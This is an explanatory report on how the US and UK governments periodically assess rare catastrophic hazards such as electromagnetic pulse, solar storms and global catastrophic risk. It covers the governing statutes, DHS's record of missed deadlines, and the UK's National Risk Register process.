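# Periodic government risk assessment of low-probability catastrophic hazards

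## What is a periodic risk assessment, and why require one for rare catastrophes?

A periodic risk assessment is a study that a government repeats at set intervals to find out which disasters could strike the country, how likely each is and how much harm it would do. Officials present the results to ministers or the legislature, who decide what to spend on prevention and on plans for the aftermath. Such assessments are routine for floods and storms, which have long historical records. A few laws extend the practice to catastrophes that happen once a century or less, or have never happened, such as a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, the eruption of a supervolcano or an accident with a new technology like advanced artificial intelligence. The United States has two such laws, one requiring an assessment of electromagnetic pulse every four years and the other an assessment of global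 catastrophic risk every ten years. The United Kingdom's national risk assessment covers both rare and common disasters.

### Hazard, threat and risk

The vocabulary comes from emergency management. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which carries most of the duties under both American laws, keeps a lexicon that defines a hazard as a natural or man-made source of harm that nobody directs at a target, whereas a threat has a target (DHS, 2010). A solar storm is therefore a hazard, and a planned attack on a power station is a threat. Officials do not always follow this distinction. *Definitions*, a training page of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), counts natural occurrences among threats, and Congress counts asteroids among them too.

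The distinction still matters because attackers, unlike storms, react to defences. DHS calls the risk from attackers adaptive and the risk from storms non-adaptive. Guards at one power station may lead an attacker to choose another, so the chance of an attack depends partly on what the government has already done to prevent it.

Likelihood is the chance that an event happens, expressed as a number or a word such as "unlikely". Consequence is the event's effect, which assessors usually measure in lives, money, lost capacity to carry out essential functions, and psychological harm. Risk combines the two, most crudely by multiplying them. By that method, an event with a 1-in-10 chance each year of killing 100 people and an event with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing a million both produce ten expected deaths a year. A sensible government would still treat them differently, because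 the larger event would overwhelm every service at once and there is no record of past cases to learn from. Ordinary emergency services can cope with the smaller event, which does leave a record. According to the lexicon, counting past occurrences cannot generally yield precise probabilities for new or rare events. This difficulty sets rare catastrophes apart from the other hazards that governments assess.

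Congress defines terms for the very largest risks in section 821 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and global catastrophic risk concerns events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Many writers use "existential risk" more broadly, to include a collapse from which humanity could never recover.

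The same section defines two further terms with lower thresholds. "Global catastrophic and existential threats" covers anything that could destroy critical infrastructure or make it fail systemically, even if civilisation carries on. The statute's examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet collisions, abrupt climate change, and intentional or accidental harm from emerging technologies. A "catastrophic incident" need only cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in one area, so a very severe hurricane would qualify. None of these definitions sets a numerical threshold, so two careful assessors could disagree over whether a nuclear war between two regional powers would "significantly" set back civilisation.

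### EMP and GMD

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy that can disrupt or damage electrical equipment. Defence planners worry most about the kind produced by a nuclear weapon exploding roughly 40 kilometres or more above the ground, the height given in U.S. Executive Order 13865 of 2019. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules. The electrons radiate as the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, and wires far below pick up the pulse. It can cover a very large area and arrives almost at once. The U.S. EMP statute requires the department to study whether grid operators could receive an alert within milliseconds of the explosion.

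A geomagnetic disturbance (GMD) is a temporary change in the Earth's magnetic field that follows an eruption on the Sun. The changing field drives currents through long conductors such as transmission lines, and these currents can overheat transformers or shut down parts of the grid. The largest GMD since modern records began, the Carrington Event of 1859, happened before power grids existed. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the report of a select committee on national risk planning, puts the likely warning time for the UK at 12 hours. Forecasters would learn the storm's polarity, which determines how severe its effects are, only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. The executive order classes a GMD as a natural form of EMP. The statute names GMDs and EMPs separately but handles them together, even though a GMD is a hazard and an EMP is usually a threat. This makes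 practical sense because both can take down a grid and much of the recovery work is the same.

### The assessment cycle

The American laws make the assessment part of a five-step cycle: assess, brief, plan, exercise, and revise. The EMP statute is the easier one to follow because it assigns nearly every step to a named official.

The Secretary of Homeland Security conducts the assessment with the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and Commerce. Intelligence agencies supply the part about adversaries. For global catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA must coordinate with senior officials from sixteen parts of the government, including the President's national security adviser and officials from NASA.

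The four secretaries then brief nine congressional committees, including those that oversee energy, the armed forces and homeland security. The global catastrophic risk law instead requires a written report to four committees. A written report can reach the public, whereas a briefing can happen behind closed doors and leave nothing to check later. In the UK, senior officials and ministers receive the assessment and sign it off.

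FEMA plans who would do what after an electromagnetic pulse or a geomagnetic storm, working with the federal cybersecurity agency and, for the grid, the energy authorities. It then runs a national exercise in which officials apply the plan to an invented disaster to find where it fails. An after-action report records what went wrong. The U.S. Code requires the Department of Homeland Security to send Congress such a report within a year of the exercise on catastrophic incidents.

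In the last step, officials correct the plan, refer gaps in knowledge to researchers and apply the lessons to the next assessment. The EMP statute also directs the department to use each assessment to decide which infrastructure to protect first. The cycle's effect is limited here because private companies own much of that infrastructure and the statute's technical benchmarks for them are voluntary.

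### One per cent a year

Take a hazard with a 1% chance of occurring in any one year. The chance that it stays away for a year is 0.99. If each year is independent of the last, the chance that it stays away for *n* years is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one occurrence is whatever remains:

P(at least once in *n* years) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Period | Chance of at least one occurrence |
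|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% |
| 4 years | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 9.6% |
| 30 years | 26.0% |

Flood officials use the same calculation. According to *Defining Flood Risks*, an archived US government page, a 1% annual chance of flooding comes to 26% over a 30-year mortgage, and homeowners in such a zone must buy flood insurance if their lender is federally regulated or insured. The rule makes households act on a 1% annual risk because they will be exposed to it for thirty years. The phrase "100-year flood" obscures this cumulative risk. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that the phrase means a flood with a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any one year, so a flood last year does not make this year safe.

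The formula assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is reasonable for floods on many rivers. But big solar storms are more common near the peaks of the Sun's roughly eleven-year cycle, and the chance of a nuclear attack changes with world politics. For these hazards, the table is only a guide to how small annual chances add up.

According to the table, there is a 96% chance that no disaster happens during a politician's four-year term. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the disaster would cost the country £1 billion and that spending £10 million on preparation each term would halve the loss. The expected saving is 3.9% of £500 million, or about £20 million a term, which is twice the cost of preparing. The country should clearly spend the money, but the politician will probably have left office by the time the disaster happens. Of every 25 office-holders who pay for preparation,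 24 will leave with a bill and no disaster to show for it, while those who don't can spend the £10 million on something voters will notice.

Sir David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, specialists in risk communication at Cambridge, told the House of Lords committee in evidence that any one major risk is unlikely to strike during a government's term, "so no government is incentivised to prepare for them". A government that reasons this way about one hazard will reason the same way about the others, even though the chance that at least one of them strikes may be high. With twenty unrelated hazards at 1% a year each, that chance is 55% over four years. This is a strong reason to assess rare catastrophes together, since each looks negligible on its own.

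### The case for a schedule in law

There is some evidence that voters reinforce the problem. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although the paper estimates that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. The House of Lords committee cites research that puts the average return lower, at about four to one. Such estimates rely on disasters common enough to leave records, so neither ratio is a reliable guide to the return on preparing for an EMP attack.

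Later work disputes the view that voters are short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that the public wants preparedness more than legislators suppose. If so, the problem is politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters. That is a more hopeful diagnosis, but politicians who wrongly think voters are short-sighted will still underspend on preparedness.

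Attention to rare catastrophes also fades for mundane reasons. The British government suspended its ministerial subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies in July 2019, about six months before COVID-19 reached the country. A prime minister can close a cabinet committee without anyone's approval, but a government that wants to end a statutory duty has to go back to the legislature and do it publicly.

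The best argument for a legal deadline, as most of its supporters would probably agree, is that it exposes neglect on the day the report is due, when named committees can ask a named official where it is. Without a deadline, neglect comes to light when the disaster happens, probably under that official's successor. Neither American law penalizes a missed deadline, so the force of the duty depends on whether the committees ask for the report.

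Advocates also argue that assessment would help keep governments from being caught by surprise. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, written in support of a US bill, says that pandemics and climate change caught the government "flat-footed" and presents systematic study as the solution.

### The case against

Britain's experience with COVID-19 is evidence against that last argument. The government had ranked a pandemic in its highest tier of security risks for a decade before the virus appeared, yet it was unprepared. Its published 2017 register had projected around 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. The House of Lords committee concluded that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could mislead and produce "a false sense of confidence". An official who sees a risk listed with a score and a responsible department may reasonably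 assume that somebody is dealing with it. The episode does not show, however, that Britain would have done better with no assessment.

A fixed list also has the weakness of treating each risk separately. The Hazards Forum, a British safety body, told the Lords select committee on national resilience that risks interact and compound, and that conventional frameworks handle this badly. For example, a storm that knocks out the power grid during an epidemic does more harm than the two would in total if they happened at different times.

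A periodic requirement can also lead officials to write a report only because it is due. If nobody enforces anything but the deadline, the easiest way to comply is to update the previous text and circulate it for signature. Ministerial clearance is the only point at which a politician takes responsibility for the result, but the director of the UK's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the unit that compiled the British assessment, told the committee only that he was "pretty sure" departments cleared their final assessments with their ministers.

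A duty to report also brings neither money nor power. Under the U.S. Code, the global catastrophic risk law gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. A report has less influence than a minister, and Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, doubted that even a dedicated minister for resilience would help, since he expected the Treasury to underfund the post for the same reasons as before.

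The price of the study is the least persuasive objection, because it is trivial compared with the losses in question. The shortage of qualified people is a stronger objection. Two Bristol scientists, Sir Stephen Sparks and Willy Aspinall, told the committee that professionals trained in risk science are in critically short supply. Working on a statutory report takes them away from fixing problems.

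These objections are more about what an assessment must contain than about when it is due. The American law on global catastrophic risk partly addresses the worry about false confidence by requiring reports to state their uncertainties and explain the assessment's limitations. The House of Lords committee found the British system deficient and recommended adding to the government's obligations by creating an independent office to audit the country's preparedness and setting a spending target tied to the capabilities that office judged necessary.

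## What do the two main American laws require, and has it been done?

The two American laws differ most in what they require an assessment to contain. The law on electromagnetic pulse (EMP) specifies who must do almost every task and by when, but hardly describes the assessment itself. The law on global catastrophic risk describes the required contents of the report in detail, but sets no date for the planning that should follow. The government missed deadlines under both laws. Six of the twelve duties under the EMP law were still unfinished in March 2021, after their deadlines had passed, and the first assessment of global catastrophic risk came out about ten months late.

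### From audit to statute

Congress had been asking for work on EMP for more than a decade before it made the assessment a legal duty. An expert commission it set up made recommendations in 2008. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how closely the agencies' work matched those recommendations.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016) reports that DHS had taken some steps, such as writing guidelines on protecting communications equipment from an electromagnetic pulse. But DHS had not settled which of its offices was responsible for electromagnetic risks, so people in one part of the department knew little of what others were doing. It had also missed chances to collect the information on threats, vulnerabilities and consequences needed for a proper risk assessment. Neither DHS nor the Department of Energy reported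 any attempt to identify the most critical parts of the electricity system. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, had done a related study in 2013 without involving either department.

GAO has since marked all its recommendations as implemented, but on modest grounds. It closed the one about responsibilities after DHS sent a description of a working group and its members' roles. It closed the one about research priorities largely on evidence that an industry task force existed, that officials had briefed it and that a joint strategy with industry listed further studies. The recommendation to identify critical equipment stayed open until at least July 2020, when DHS confirmed that the Department of Energy had supplied a list of components whose failure could bring down the system. These are reasonable administrative steps, but the word "implemented"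 could easily mislead readers, because none of the steps by itself protects a transformer.

In December 2016 Congress gave DHS six months to compare the risks from EMP and GMD and recommend a strategy for protecting critical infrastructure. The deadline passed on 23 June 2017, and three days later the chair of a House subcommittee wrote to the department. *FOIA with DHS Reveals Congressional Frustration on EMP / GMD*, by the campaigner Mabee (2019), takes this account from the committee's annual report. Supporters of legal deadlines could fairly point out that the committee noticed the lapse within days, but DHS did not issue the strategy until October 2018, more than fifteen months late.

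President Trump signed Executive Order 13865 on 26 March 2019. It required DHS to produce an EMP risk assessment within a year and repeat it every four years, and to report to the President every two years on protective technology. It made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for judging which adversaries could carry out an EMP attack and how likely one was. But an executive order binds only the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it.

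Senators Ron Johnson and Gary Peters proposed a section on EMP and GMD for the annual defence bill that June (Congressional Record, 2019). A section with the same title became law in December 2019 as section 1740 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020. Its main provisions are now in section 195f(d) of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. On its web page *Electromagnetic Pulse and Geomagnetic Disturbance*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads DHS's work on EMP, treats section 1740 as the order put into law.

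Congress changed several of the order's requirements. It required the assessment and the technology report to be sent to Congress. It added the Secretary of Commerce, whose department forecasts solar storms, to the secretaries of Homeland Security, Defense and Energy. It asked for the technology report every four years instead of every two, and it ended the duties to brief and report in 2032, whereas the order had no end date.

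Congress, however, kept the President's deadline of 26 March 2020 for the first briefing, a year after the order and 97 days after the act became law. DHS had been working under the order since the previous spring, but this was still little time for a study that four departments had to agree on.

### What the EMP law requires

The clause on the risk assessment names the four secretaries and calls for intelligence on the threat, but it prescribes no method. It does not require an estimate of likelihood, a statement of uncertainty or even a written document, so a set of classified slides would satisfy it. The briefings continue every four years "until 2032", which leaves it unclear whether the secretaries must give one in 2032 itself. The clause was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026, and the next briefing is due in March 2028.

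Several other clauses deal with what Congress called the "modeling shortfall". The United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere in the late 1950s and early 1960s, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended those tests. Researchers have since relied on theory, laboratory tests of components, and solar storms, which resemble only the last part of a nuclear pulse. This history comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (2022). Nobody has observed what a nuclear pulse does to a modern grid, and experts disagree about how much damage it would do.

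DHS therefore had to send Congress a research plan by 26 March 2020 to "rapidly address" the shortfall. By 20 December 2020 it had to review existing test data on how EMPs and GMDs affect infrastructure and identify the gaps. It then had 180 days to write a plan for filling those gaps in every sector. Federal agencies must carry out that plan, but participation is voluntary for private companies. The technology report to Congress, due every four years starting on 21 December 2020, must cover the available protective technology and its shortcomings.

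FEMA had to write plans for response and recovery by 19 June 2020, and to hold a national exercise by 21 December 2020 to test the country's readiness for "an EMP or extreme GMD event". The law requires the assessment, the briefing and the technology report to be repeated, but it requires only one exercise to test the resulting plans. After that, FEMA need only include these events in its scenarios "to the extent practicable".

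*Request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Waller, 2023) reproduces the full text of Section 1740, which also contains one-off duties outside the main text of the Code. DHS and the Department of Defense each had to run a pilot test of protective engineering by 22 September 2020, DHS on the most vulnerable critical infrastructure and Defense at a strategic military base. DHS also had to report on what a pulse or a solar storm would do to communications networks. Agencies that support the government's essential functions had to update their operational plans.

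The deadlines are in an odd order. The assessment should draw on test data, but the review of that data was due almost nine months after the first briefing, so a department that met every deadline exactly could have briefed Congress on the risk before learning what its data lacked. The plan for improving the models was due on the same day as the briefing that relied on them.

### The delivery record on EMP

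The Congressional Research Service's *Space Weather* (2022) lists the status of twelve duties under section 1740. A CISA official provided most of the information by email in March 2021, and the Congressional Research Service did not verify it independently.

| Duty | Deadline | Reported status, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Update agencies' operational plans | 20 March 2020 | Department of Energy said its own plans covered EMP and GMD |
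| Brief Congress on the risk assessment | 26 March 2020 | Postponed to the end of September 2021 |
| Send Congress the research plan | 26 March 2020 | Pending |
| Distribute information on EMP and GMD | From 19 June 2020 | Continuing through existing programmes |
| Write response and recovery plans | 19 June 2020 | Compliance through existing plans |
| DHS pilot test | 22 September 2020 | Expected in July 2021 |
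| Defense pilot test | 22 September 2020 | Under way in San Antonio |
| Review test data | 20 December 2020 | No information |
| Hold a national exercise | 21 December 2020 | Complete, December 2020 |
| Brief Congress on public alert systems | 21 December 2020 | Complete, 2 November 2020 |
| Report on technology | 21 December 2020 | Draft under review |
| Report on communications networks | 21 December 2020 | Expected in January 2022 |

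Some of the reported compliance covers only part of the duty. The law requires a briefing on public alert systems for nine committees, but the entry for that briefing mentions only the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The entry on operational plans covers a single department, although the duty applies to every agency that supports an essential function.

FEMA met the duty to write response plans mainly by adopting an existing one. According to DHS's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Program Status Report* (2020), FEMA decided to use a 2017 plan for long power cuts as the baseline for EMP too. This is a sensible start because much of the harm would come from the loss of power. But a pulse could also destroy the same kind of component in many places at once, and DHS acknowledged in the report that repairs might then stall for lack of parts and people. A plan for ordinary power cuts may rely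 on help from neighboring regions.

The risk assessment itself fared worst. In August 2020, five months after the first briefing was due, DHS was still refining the models it needed for the assessment. By March 2021 it had postponed the briefing to September 2021, the end of the fiscal year. In March 2022 librarians at the Congressional Research Service searched departmental press releases, annual reports, the Congressional Record and committee reports for updates. The entry for the briefing still gave the September 2021 date, which suggests that they found no public sign of it. That December the Congressional Research Service still described work on earlier EMP mandates as continuing.

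A second briefing was due on 26 March 2024 and a second technology report on 21 December 2024. It is unclear whether Congress received either. As of September 2025, CISA's EMP page did not mention the four-yearly assessment, and its newest dated notice was from May 2021. This is weak evidence of neglect, since the briefing could have been private, but it shows how little an outsider can check. In October 2023 Waller, co-director of a campaign group called the Secure the Grid Coalition, filed a freedom of information request for every DHS record on these duties. Anything the federal government shares with states under the statute's EMP provisions is also exempt from the states' own open-records laws.

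The exercise is the duty that DHS most clearly reported meeting on time, but the entry doesn't list a scenario, participants or results. It cannot have been that year's National Level Exercise, a large event FEMA holds every two years, because that was about cybersecurity and FEMA cancelled most of it. DHS had earlier said it was planning an EMP exercise that would challenge planners' assumptions. The reported exercise took place before the risk assessment was ready for Congress, so it could not have tested plans based on the finished assessment.

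Later official statements about solar storms are hard to reconcile with the national exercise of December 2020. *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise*, an abstract by the planners of a later exercise, states that no comprehensive exercise had yet tested national preparedness for space weather. The later exercise took place on 8–9 May 2024. *Nation's First Space Weather Simulation Exercise Examines U.S. Preparedness* (2025), from NOAA, the federal agency that forecasts space weather, calls it the country's first end-to-end tabletop exercise on the subject. (In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis.) The most likely explanation is the word "or" in the statute, which allowed FEMA to comply by rehearsing a nuclear pulse and leaving out the solar storm, even though only the storm is certain to happen eventually. The 2024 exercise did at least produce a public report, NASA's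 *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* (2025).

COVID-19 accounts for some of the delay. The pandemic became FEMA's top priority in March 2020, when the first briefing was due. DHS also wrote in August 2020 that its models for ranking critical infrastructure had taken longer than planned. Money was another constraint, since Section 1740 provides none and DHS planned to test vulnerable components only "as funding becomes available".

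The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because DHS had already been late with the strategy due in 2017. It was also late with the 2023 edition of its review of the nation's homeland security strategy, which the law requires every four years. GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025) found that DHS had not fully met 10 of the 21 legal requirements for that edition. Some outside organisations told GAO that DHS had not consulted them before drafting the report, or had not consulted them at all. Three late documents are too few to prove a habit, but a legislature that relies on a deadline alone should probably expect DHS to miss it.

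### What the global catastrophic risk law requires

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022, also as part of a defence authorisation act. It is codified in sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. DHS had to send its first report to four congressional committees within a year, and it must send another every ten years, with no end date. The House Committee on Homeland Security is not one of the four, although its Senate counterpart is.

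Each report must contain expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The total depends heavily on how the threats are related. Suppose, for illustration, that experts give two threats a 10% chance each over 30 years. If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If one tends to bring on the other, as a nuclear war might bring on an epidemic, the chance of at least one falls towards 10%, but the chance of both rises. The law does not specify how experts should handle this, so readers of the total need to know what the experts assumed.

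The report must also analyse the most worrying threats one by one, but Congress asked for figures on these only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The requirement for a total has no such exception. Read literally, the U.S. Code obliges experts to give a figure for all the threats together even when they cannot give one for each. They can do this by asking people directly for an overall judgement, but nobody could then check the total by adding up its parts.

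A separate clause requires a comprehensive list of possible threats, including those that may be very unlikely. This is a useful safeguard against officials dropping a threat because it seems improbable and never having to defend that judgement. If the threat stays on the list with a low estimate, others can question the estimate.

DHS must state its uncertainties and limitations, and explain how research, money or new powers could overcome the limitations. This gives the department a reason to admit what it doesn't know, since doing so can support a request for resources. The report must include both technical explanations and ones a lay reader can follow, and it may recommend new laws.

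DHS must also forecast whether the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly over the next ten years and explain why, in both words and numbers. The reports are ten years apart, so each forecast has to serve until the next report. Congress may have seen that this is a long time to rely on one forecast, because it also asked for proposals on how to assess the risk "on an ongoing basis", though it did not require DHS to act on them.

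RAND, a research organisation, carried out the first assessment for DHS and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline of 23 December 2023. The law requires DHS to send the report to the committees but does not require publication, so the publication date does not show when Congress first saw it. The next assessment is due in December 2033.

Section 825 limits the Secretary's new authority to coordination. The Secretary must consult experts in other departments and private companies, but cannot use this law to make a company hand over data or another department lend its staff. This limit matters because specialists on nuclear weapons, disease and asteroids mostly work for other departments, and many of those who understand new technologies work for private companies.

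### The catastrophic incident annex

Besides the assessment, the law requires DHS to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These standing plans set out how federal agencies work together on tasks such as response and recovery. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophic incident.

American disaster relief normally works from the bottom up. Local officials respond first, the state helps them, and the federal government reinforces both. The annex has to assume that this arrangement has broken down. Its authors must suppose that:

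- several kinds of critical infrastructure are out of action, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water;
- state and local governments have suffered as badly as everyone else or can barely function;
- the emergency exceeds what those governments can handle under the usual disaster relief laws;
- the armed forces are fighting an adversary or cannot give much help for some other reason.

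These assumptions are the best part of the law because they stop planners from filling a gap by writing that the Army will deliver the water or that a neighbouring state will send generators. Planners have to work out what people could do with little outside help, so the strategy covers household readiness, public alerts in periods of heightened threat, domestic stocks of essential goods and relief from allied countries. A plan that works under these conditions should also work in milder ones.

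Congress set no deadline for the annex. FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year after the annex is added, and DHS must send Congress an after-action report within a year of the exercise. If the annex is never finished, neither deadline takes effect, and a congressional committee has no missed deadline to cite. Like the EMP law, this one requires only one exercise.

It is also unclear whether DHS has completed the annex. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), which covers FEMA's largest exercises up to July 2026, describes none of them as a test of this strategy. FEMA could have tested it in a smaller exercise, so this does not show that the department failed to do the work.

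### Other recurring duties

Several other duties overlap with these two laws. The PROSWIFT Act of 2020 requires the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to update a strategy for observing space weather "periodically", according to the Congressional Research Service. That word sets no deadline, so there is no date by which an update is due. The agencies involved must send Congress a plan for carrying out the strategy and make the plan public. This lets outsiders see what the agencies intend to do, which the EMP law does not guarantee.

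| Duty | Interval | Author | Recipient | Exercise | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMP and GMD risk assessment | 4 years | Secretaries of Homeland Security, Defense, Energy and Commerce | Nine committees, by briefing | One, due December 2020 | 2032 |
| EMP and GMD technology report | 4 years | DHS with other departments | Nine committees, in writing | None | 2032 |
| Global catastrophic risk report | 10 years | DHS with FEMA | Four committees, in writing | One, within a year of the annex | None |
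| Space weather strategy | No fixed interval | White House science office with other agencies | Congress and the public receive the plan for carrying it out | Tabletop exercise in May 2024 | None stated |
| Homeland security review | 4 years | DHS | Congress | None stated | None stated |
| National Level Exercise | 2 years | FEMA | Participants; results not public | The duty is itself an exercise | None stated |

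The Director of National Intelligence also gives Congress an assessment of worldwide threats every year, and the Department of Health and Human Services renews a national health security strategy every four years. A planetary defence tabletop exercise in February 2022 was devoted to asteroids.

Congress has not required anyone to coordinate these schedules. An EMP briefing in 2028 will come four years after the 2024 report on global catastrophic risk and five years before the one due in 2033. The Department of Energy and the Department of Health and Human Services also run large exercises of their own, and the Congressional Research Service notes that nobody has to coordinate them with FEMA's or combine their lessons.

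FEMA runs the National Level Exercise but does not choose its subject directly. The priorities often come from a committee of the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy. The seven exercises from 2014 to 2026 have dealt with earthquakes, hurricanes, terrorism and cyberattacks, and none has centred on EMP or a solar storm. Those choices are easy to defend, since hurricanes come every year. Officials will keep passing over a hazard that may not occur for a century unless a law specifically requires more than one exercise on it.

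## What do other countries require?

The United Kingdom revises its national risk assessment far more often than the American laws require, but no statute obliges its central government to make one. British law instead requires local bodies such as fire services and councils to assess risks. In the European Union, member states must send the European Commission a summary of their national assessments every three years, and Germany's interior ministry must report to parliament every year. All these systems are limited to national emergencies. Only the American law on global catastrophic risk requires an assessment of events that could set back civilisation as a whole.

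### Local duties in British law

The main British statute on emergencies is the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Section 2 requires Category 1 responders, public bodies that include the police, fire and ambulance services and local authorities, to assess the risk of an emergency "from time to time". They must also keep plans for continuing their own work and for limiting harm, consider after each assessment whether to change those plans, and arrange to warn the public. They have to publish assessments and plans only as far as publication would help people prevent an emergency or deal with one. Utilities and transport operators are Category 2 responders, with lighter duties to cooperate and share information.

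The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in a place in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. A flood in one town and the eruption of a supervolcano would both meet this definition, but the Act does not require a fire service to spend time on supervolcanoes.

Ministers set out the details in regulations in 2005. The part headed *Duty to assess risk of emergency occurring* limits the duty to emergencies that may affect the responder's own area. Responders in each area of England and Wales must jointly keep a community risk register and send copies to neighbouring areas. They do this through local resilience forums, of which England has 38. A minister may also issue guidance on how likely an emergency is, which responders such as fire services must take into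 account, or a finished assessment, which they must adopt. This is sensible because no county can estimate the chance of a pandemic by itself, but no minister has a duty to produce a national assessment.

The Act allows ministers to fix the timing of local assessments, but the rules on sharing them also use the phrase "from time to time", so British law sets no firm timetable for assessing the risks. It does require the government to review the regulations on risk assessment every five years, as the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) explains.

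### How the national assessment works

The UK Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, calls the national arrangements "non-statutory". They rest on each minister's accountability to Parliament. The government's full assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), is classified, but there is a public version, the National Risk Register (NRR).

Each risk in the NSRA has a lead government department, normally the one that deals with the subject every day. The energy department, for example, is responsible for the risk of a national power cut. The lead department also writes the assessment. Its staff know the subject, but they also have an interest in the result. A department might score a risk low to avoid awkward questions about its plans, or high to support a request for money.

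An older method paper, released as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes how a risk gets into the NSRA. A department proposes the risk and supplies the evidence. A cross-government steering group considers whether its consequences differ from those of risks already in the assessment, and whether it is much more likely than similar ones. If the group accepts the risk, its owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The owner then enters the likelihood and expected harm in a spreadsheet, and a Cabinet Office unit converts the entries into scores and challenges any that look wrong.

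Outside experts serve as reviewers. The method paper lists ten expert groups, on subjects from cyberattacks to human behaviour, but they reviewed only the risks that involve the most departments. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Cabinet Office, describes a somewhat stronger arrangement in which an independent chair leads each panel. The Cabinet Office has also piloted independent panels to examine the government's plans for the largest emergencies. Its assessment of 23 response capabilities included a "red team", a group assigned to look for weaknesses, but that assessment remains internal.

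The government has published the register since 2008, usually every two or three years. Until recently, officials revised the whole NSRA in rounds. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), issued that January, was the first edition to draw on a "dynamic" process in which departments reassess individual risks as circumstances change. The next edition followed eighteen months later.

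Rolling revision lets the assessment keep up with events, which a ten-year cycle cannot do. But without a fixed review date for each risk, outsiders cannot tell when a review is overdue. A department could leave an obscure hazard unreviewed for years while the register as a whole appeared up to date. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the assessment method, partly so that departments can consider more than one scenario for each risk, and plans to apply the changes from 2027.

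### The 2026 register

The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government's introduction for new readers. The assessment covers the next five years for hazards but only the next two for threats, because attackers' abilities and intentions can change quickly.

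The government counts seven new risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes, cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure, accidental damage to the gas transmission network, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. It removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain now depends on them less. It also raised the impact score for water infrastructure failure to the highest level after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than officials had expected. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen remains among the most serious risks listed.

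These changes show that frequent revision is good at accounting for recent events. Most respond to one, such as an outage, a cyberattack or a shift in energy supply. The water score is more encouraging because it changed after a closer look at an existing risk. Officials have little reason to look that closely at a hazard that causes no incidents between editions.

The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government covers chronic risks, which do their damage gradually, in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. This was published in July 2025 and includes climate change, antimicrobial resistance and artificial intelligence. Whenever departments update their assessment of an acute risk, they must show how chronic risks could make it worse. The government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public register.

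### Parliament and the question of a statutory duty

On the day the register came out, Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, gave Parliament the government's Annual Resilience Statement. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* reports that he used it to announce a public campaign on household preparedness and a large home defence exercise in 2027. The statement gives members a yearly chance to question a minister in public, which the American EMP briefings do not. But because the statement is a matter of policy, a later government could quietly drop it, as an earlier one suspended its ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards in 2019.

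Parliamentary committees also examine the system. Two days after the 2026 statement, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee questioned Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, and Roger Hargreaves, the official who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The chair told them that several witnesses thought the system was strong on response and recovery but weak on planning (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The National Audit Office, which audits the government on Parliament's behalf, has looked into preparations for severe space weather, one of the risks in the register.

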